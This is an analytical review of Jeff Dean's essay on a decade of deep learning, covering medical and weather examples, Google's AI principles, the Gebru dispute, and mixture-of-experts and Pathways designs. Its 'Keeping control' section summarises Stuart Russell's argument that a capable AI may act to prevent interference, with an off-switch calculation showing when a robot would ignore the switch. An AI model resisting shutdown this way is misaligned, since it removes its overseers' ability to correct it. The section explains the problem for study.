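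Dean also writes that retinopathy will affect 642 million people in 2040, again without a source. That figure is a projection for all people with diabetes, most of whom don't have retinopathy, as the review *Examining the growing challenge* confirms for the projection. Teo, Tham and colleagues (2021) estimated that 103 million adults had retinopathy in 2020 and that 161 million would have it in 2045, so the essay's figure is about four times too high. Dean may have meant everyone at risk. As a projection for diabetes, 642 million now looks too low. *Before the storm* cites 589 million adults in 2024 and a projected 853 million in 2050, and a steady rise between the two would pass 642 million around 2030.

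### Rain in the next few hours

Dean writes that machine learning predicts rain more accurately "on short timescales" than High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the model the US weather service uses for local forecasts. He cites a Google blog post by Jason Hickey from January 2020. HRRR divides the country into squares three kilometres wide and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in them will move, warm and condense.

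Hickey's team treated rain forecasting as an image problem. Within about ten minutes, their network turned recent radar images into a map of the coming rain, divided into one-kilometre squares. It beat HRRR for the next few hours, but HRRR was better from about five to six hours ahead. This makes sense because most rain just drifts over an hour or two, while later forecasts depend on storms that haven't formed yet.

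Dean's claim is therefore correct, but "short" meant less than six hours. The claim was slightly out of date, because Google's next network, MetNet, had extended that limit to seven or eight hours by March 2020.

Few people in 2022 expected that neural networks would soon match the best physics-based models on global weather forecasts many days ahead, and that weather services would adopt them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own network, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with AIGFS, which it developed from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. An AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based equivalent, though the first version was worse at predicting hurricane strength.

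Both services still run their physics-based models, and the networks depend on those models for training data and for a starting description of the current weather. Even so, this is the only one of the four examples where Dean claimed too little.

### Mostly Google's examples

The survey is a poor guide to how the whole field was doing, because most of its examples come from Google. Of its 26 notes (21 to 46), 14 cite at least one post on Google's own blogs. The essay cites such posts for the fly brain and rain forecast examples above, and gives no source for the eye disease example. Of these examples, only the cancer study is supported by a journal article, and that study tested a Google tool.

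As Google's head of research, Dean naturally knew the company's own work best, and much of that work was good. But blog posts rarely dwell on failures, and the problems in the Thai clinics are an example of what they leave out. Dean also barely mentions AlphaFold, which is strong evidence of what deep learning can do in science. Developed by Google's sister company DeepMind, it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 it came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Dean's text mentions only "protein folding", in a parenthesis about transformers, and AlphaFold's name appears in a note.

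### Principles, and who can change them

Dean discusses harm in two short paragraphs near the end of the essay. He writes that researchers should review their work for bias, fairness, privacy and other social effects, and that organisations should publish principles, as Google did in 2018. He hopes this will become standard for all machine learning research. He doesn't discuss any case of harm, or what should happen when someone breaks a principle.

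Google wrote its AI principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Dean lists the general aims in the principles but omits the applications that Google said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. These exclusions were the most specific commitment in the document.

In February 2025, Google removed it. In a blog post explaining the new version, Hassabis and James Manyika, the guest editor of the *Daedalus* issue and by then a Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons. A company can withdraw principles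 that it wrote for itself, so they are a weak basis for the standard Dean wanted.

### The dispute with Timnit Gebru

Dean advises reviewing AI for bias, but his essay also omits a dispute in his own division over research on that subject. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which was part of the division. In 2020 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which discusses the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, which included telling her who had objected. Google ended her employment immediately, in December 2020.

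Gebru says Google fired her, but Dean told staff that she had resigned and that Google had accepted her resignation. He said that the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

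The two sides largely agree on the order of events. An offer to leave later, under certain conditions, is hardly an ordinary resignation, so Gebru's description seems more natural. Dean's criticism of the paper could still be right, but missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it.

Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its work on responsible AI, and Dean apologised to staff for how the company had handled the matter. He and Croak later wrote *A decade in deep learning, and what's next*, a post about the same ten years as the essay, in which they promise a "responsible and inclusive path forward".

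### Keeping control

Dean makes a larger omission when he proposes a system that can "generalize to solve new tasks independently". Of the safety questions it would raise, he mentions only fairness and interpretability. His proposal is close to what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers in another essay in the same issue. Russell asks what happens if AI research reaches its goal, which he defines as systems that quickly learn to do well at any task people can do (Russell, *If We Succeed*, 2022).

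Russell's argument goes like this:

1. Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and the system looks for the best way to achieve it.
2. Outside games and laboratories, people can hardly ever state everything they want completely and correctly.
3. A very capable system will therefore pursue an objective that differs from what people want.
4. It may also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering, because interference would keep it from its objective.

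His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first lets the owner switch it off, and the owner does so only when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, which it would not have if it were certain that the action was worth +10.

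The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 1 and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Russell lists as open problems that people often act against their own preferences, that preferences change, and that different people want different things. He also doubts that anyone could stop a malicious person from building an unsafe system.

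Russell's predictions about the technology have so far held up less well than Dean's. He called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data or computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI, and thought it likely that researchers would turn back towards logic and probability theory within ten years. Large neural networks have kept improving instead. But his warning about control doesn't depend on that forecast, and if Dean was right that scale would bring general systems, the problem Russell describes will come sooner.

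One defense of Dean's silence is that his subject was computing and Manyika had given half the issue to AI's effects on society. Dean did discuss the question in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he placed himself between those who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and those who see nothing to worry about.

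## One sparsely activated model for millions of tasks

Almost every system in Dean's survey did one job, so engineers had to train one network to read eye photographs, another to predict rain, and so on. Near the end of the essay, Dean proposes a single model that could perform thousands or millions of tasks and learn new ones from a few examples. It would combine three lines of research:

- Sparse activation: a sparsely activated model uses only a small part of its parameters on each input, while a dense model uses all of them.
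- AutoML, the automated search for a good model design: a program tries out many designs, trains and tests each one, and uses the results to pick better ones. This can take a lot of computing.
- Multitask and transfer learning: in multitask learning, engineers train one model on several tasks so that what it learns for one helps with the others. In transfer learning, they take a model that has already learned from plenty of data and train it a little more on a related task with less data.

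The combined model would have many components with different structures. Engineers or a learned router would combine a few of them for each task, and each component might run a small search for a design that suits its data. Easy examples would take much less computation than hard ones. Dean notes that multitask learning had so far covered at most a few dozen related tasks, usually with only images or only text.

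The essay never uses the name Pathways, which Google gave to this goal in October 2021. In Google's blog post *Introducing Pathways*, Dean describes how tasks might share skills. For example, a model that has learned to estimate the height of land from aerial images could use that skill to predict where floodwater will flow. He also wanted the model to form the same internal concept of a leopard from the written word, the spoken word or a video.

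The goal alarmed some people concerned with AI safety. In 2021, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, treated Pathways as a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. That reading was reasonable, since Dean wrote of "more general-purpose intelligent systems". But Google had announced only a research plan, and no such model existed yet.

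### How a mixture of experts works

Dean's main example of sparse activation is the mixture of experts. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, were the first to make it work in very large networks. Dean was one of the colleagues. They added a layer containing up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. For an input x, the output of the layer is

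y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The calculation goes like this:

1. The router multiplies the input by its own parameters to get a score for each expert. During training it also adds some random noise.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It raises e to the power of each remaining score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
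4. The k experts process the input, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs.

Suppose k = 2 and four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The first expert gets a weight of e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and the second gets 0.27. The other two get exactly zero, so the computer doesn't run them. If the first two experts output 10 and 20, the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 ≈ 12.7.

Because the weights are part of the calculation, training adjusts the router and the experts together. But an expert that gets slightly more inputs at the start improves faster, so the router sends it even more, and most of the others remain nearly useless. In a test with 256 experts and no correction for this imbalance, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Uneven load also wastes hardware, since the experts sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

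Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty for imbalance to the error that training reduces. They add up each expert's weights over a batch of examples, divide the standard deviation of these totals by their mean, and square the result to get the penalty. If four experts have totals of 10 each, the penalty is 0. If one has 40 and the others have none, it is 3 before scaling. A second penalty does the same for the number of examples each expert receives. With both penalties, the busiest expert had only 1.14 times the average load. The model's predictions also improved, as its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

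Sparse activation also leaves each expert with batches too small for accelerators to run efficiently. If the router picks 2 of 2,048 experts for each of 1,024 examples, an expert receives one example on average. Pooling the examples from all the machines solved this problem. With 1,024 examples on each of 64 GPUs, every expert would receive about 64 examples.

Adding experts helped only up to a point. On 100 billion words of news, a model with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity than an ordinary network that needed similar computation, but results got worse with 131,072 experts.

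### Nine times cheaper?

Dean writes that this approach made training about nine times and inference about 2.5 times more efficient, while improving translation by one BLEU point. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, on a scale up to 100.

He credits these results to Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, whose 2017 paper introduced the transformer and has nothing to do with mixtures of experts. The figures come from Shazeer and colleagues, as Dean correctly stated in his 2019 paper, so the mistake was introduced when he adapted the text for *Daedalus*. Three of the essay's notes repeat it, which mainly affects readers who look up the cited paper to check the figures.

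The numbers themselves are accurate, but they describe the most favourable of three comparisons. Shazeer and colleagues compared their model with Google's existing translation system on the company's own data and on two public datasets. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the days of training gives these totals:

| Data | Existing system, GPU-days | With experts, GPU-days | Ratio | BLEU gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
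| Google's own, English to French | 6 × 96 = 576 | 1 × 64 = 64 | 9 | 1.01 |
| Public, English to French | 6 × 96 = 576 | 3 × 64 = 192 | 3 | 1.13 |
| Public, English to German | 1 × 96 = 96 | 1 × 64 = 64 | 1.5 | 1.12 |

The existing system also ran on different GPUs, Nvidia K80s rather than the new system's K40s, so a GPU-day doesn't represent the same amount of computing for the two systems. The existing system took somewhere between 1.5 and 9 times as many GPU-days to train, and the new one translated better in every case.

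The figure for inference comes from counting multiplications. The existing system needed 214 million for each step of a translation and the new one 85 million, or 2.5 times fewer. Much of this saving came from removing 12 of the system's 17 LSTM layers, and the experts more than made up for the loss in quality. The saving in time was probably smaller. In related tests on language modelling, most of the mixtures of experts that needed the least computation ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion operations a second on each GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for ordinary networks.

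Another experiment in the same paper better supports Dean's larger proposal, because it combines sparse activation with multitask learning. Google had trained one dense model on 12 language pairs, and it translated somewhat worse than 12 separate models. A single mixture of experts beat the dense model on 11 of the pairs and the separate models on 8. It did badly from English to Korean, scoring 16.6 BLEU compared with the separate model's 19.8, apparently because the researchers had repeated a small set of examples too often. The mixture's size probably helped, since it had 8.7 billion parameters and the 12 separate models had about 3.3 billion in total, but it needed less than half as much computation per step as any one of them.

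Dean makes a weaker argument in the Pathways post. He writes that two later mixtures of experts, GShard and Switch Transformer, used less than a tenth of the energy one would expect of dense models of similar size. This is true almost by definition, since a sparse model leaves most of its parameters unused on each input. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022), the largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters but did only as much computation per input as a dense model with 2 billion. The review acknowledges that sparse models always look worse than dense ones with the same number of parameters. Comparing models trained on the same hardware is more useful, and by that measure Switch Transformers still had a large advantage, training four to seven times faster than dense models.

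### What Google built first

Google also used the name Pathways for a software system meant to train such models. Barham and colleagues tested it on language models with up to 11 billion parameters, and it trained them at the same speed as JAX. When it split one model across two separate groups of TPUs, training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single group with the same total number of chips.

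These tests show that the system trained the models of the time well. But it lacked the feature that Dean's proposal needed most, an efficient way to send each example, or even each word, through different parts of a model and update only those parts. Barham and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to do this, but left an efficient method to future work.

The best-known model Google trained with the system was PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced in April 2022. PaLM was dense and worked only with text, so it lacked both the sparse activation and the several senses that Dean had promised six months earlier, although its paper's title includes the name Pathways.

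Sparse models were already competitive by then. Fedus and colleagues report that ST-MoE, a sparse model whose original training used about a twentieth as much computation as PaLM's, beat PaLM on a set of language-understanding tests after extra training for those tests. But they also report that sparse models were more likely to become unstable during training, and often did worse than dense models when researchers adapted them to new tasks, especially those that required reasoning. The second problem was awkward for Dean, who wanted sparse models so that they could take on new tasks.

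### The closest match to the design

Andrea Gesmundo and Dean built small versions of the proposed system themselves. Their method worked like this:

1. They began with a transformer that could already classify images.
2. For each new task, a program copied an existing model and changed it at random. It could make new, trainable copies of some layers and adjust training settings such as the size of each update. The new model shared all its other layers with the old one and could not alter them.
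3. The program trained the new model on the task and discarded it if it did no better than its parent.
4. After several rounds, it kept the best model for that task and moved on to the next.

This is a form of AutoML. Because the layers used for old tasks never change, it avoids catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

*muNet* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022) tested the method on ten image tasks. Average accuracy was 2.39% higher than with the usual approach of retraining a copy of the model for each task, and the system used 47% fewer parameters per task. The paper suggested that tens of millions of people who know nothing about machine learning might one day teach such a system by contributing tasks and examples.

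Later the same month, *An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022) described a larger version, which started with 307 million parameters and grew to 13.1 billion as 69 image tasks were added. Separate copies of the original model for each task would have needed about 21.2 billion parameters (69 × 307 million), so sharing saved about 38%. Each task used only 2.3% of the expanded model's parameters, about as many as the original model had.

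Some of the sharing was what Dean had hoped for. One task was to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in a photograph, with only 1,000 examples. The program built a model for it from earlier models that had learned to estimate the distance to the nearest object and to count vehicles. Its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 79.9% for a standard retrained model. But on a task that required judging the angle of an object, the method reached only 33%, while an earlier specialised method had reached 100%.

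Critics wrote online that the paper's experiment had taken 17,810 TPU core-hours to beat the record on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 0.03 percentage points. They argued that chance or a few mislabelled images could explain such a difference, and that only researchers at a rich company could afford the experiment.

The final gain was slightly larger, from 99.40% to 99.49%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the number of mistakes fell from 60 to 51. Gesmundo and Dean describe this in their abstract as a 15% reduction in error, which is correct but makes a difference of nine images seem large. They also ran the full sequence of tasks only once. The critics were right that the record meant little, but it is unfair to attribute all the computing to one score, because it went into a system for dozens of tasks.

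A larger limitation is that the system selects its layers by task rather than by input, so a person has to say which task each image belongs to. A new task needs labelled examples and another round of training. All 69 tasks are image classification, which is much narrower than "the full range of application areas" in the essay.

### Prompts instead of components

Meanwhile, other researchers had found a simpler way for one model to do many tasks. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Users could get it to do a new task by describing it or giving examples in the prompt. If the prompt contained three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French for the fourth. Its parameters didn't change, and nobody had to add a component.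 PaLM worked the same way.

Dean proposed his design in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, but leaving GPT-3 out of the 2022 essay was a serious omission. By then, prompting offered much of what he hoped to get from his more complicated design. Predicting text is arguably itself multitask learning, since the text includes translations, sums, computer code and answers to questions. Developers now also train language models directly on large collections of tasks written as instructions. Dean was therefore right that training on many tasks helps with new ones, but he did not foresee that ordinary language could replace separate components.

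Google's Gemini models combine this route with parts of Dean's proposal. The first version, released in December 2023, was trained on text, images, audio and video together. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was a mixture of experts. In April 2025, Google let developers limit how much reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash writes before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had all three features.

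| | Gesmundo and Dean, 2022 | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 69 kinds of image classification | anything a user can describe in a prompt |
| Inputs | images | text, images, audio and video |
| What determines the active parameters | the task | each small piece of the input |
| Adding a task | more training on labelled examples | instructions or examples in the prompt |
| Computation | the same for every image in a task | more for longer reasoning |

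Sparse activation has succeeded more clearly than any other part of the proposal, both at Google and elsewhere. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5%, for each token.

But the experts in such models are not the task components that Dean described. Researchers who examined which words went to which experts in earlier language models mostly found simple patterns, such as experts for punctuation, numbers, proper names or the word "the". Fedus and colleagues cite a model that assigned words to experts by a fixed random rule and performed about as well as models that learned the assignment. As they point out, looking only at words may miss subtler specialisation, but there is little sign of separate experts for subjects such as medicine and music.

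Dean's idea of using less computation on easy inputs has come true in a different form. A standard mixture of experts uses different parameters for different pieces of text, but the same amount of computation for each. Gemini varies the total by writing more or less. Each word takes about the same amount of computation, so writing 10,000 words for a hard question takes roughly 100 times as much as writing 100 words for an easy one. Developers also offer smaller models for simple work. In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, Dean stressed techniques for transferring the abilities of large models to smaller ones that are cheaper and respond faster. This approach means offering several models, whereas the essay proposed one.

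The varied structure that Dean proposes has been the least successful part of his design. Most sparse models use experts of the same type and size because this is simpler and suits existing chips, as Fedus and colleagues explain. A model made of many different components would lose some of the speed that accelerators, which Dean praises in the first half of the essay, gain from large, regular matrix calculations.

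Dean still wanted such a design in 2025. In his February interview with Patel, he said that current mixtures of experts were too regular, with experts of equal size and paths that merge again too quickly. He hoped for a more organic structure whose parts different teams could improve separately.
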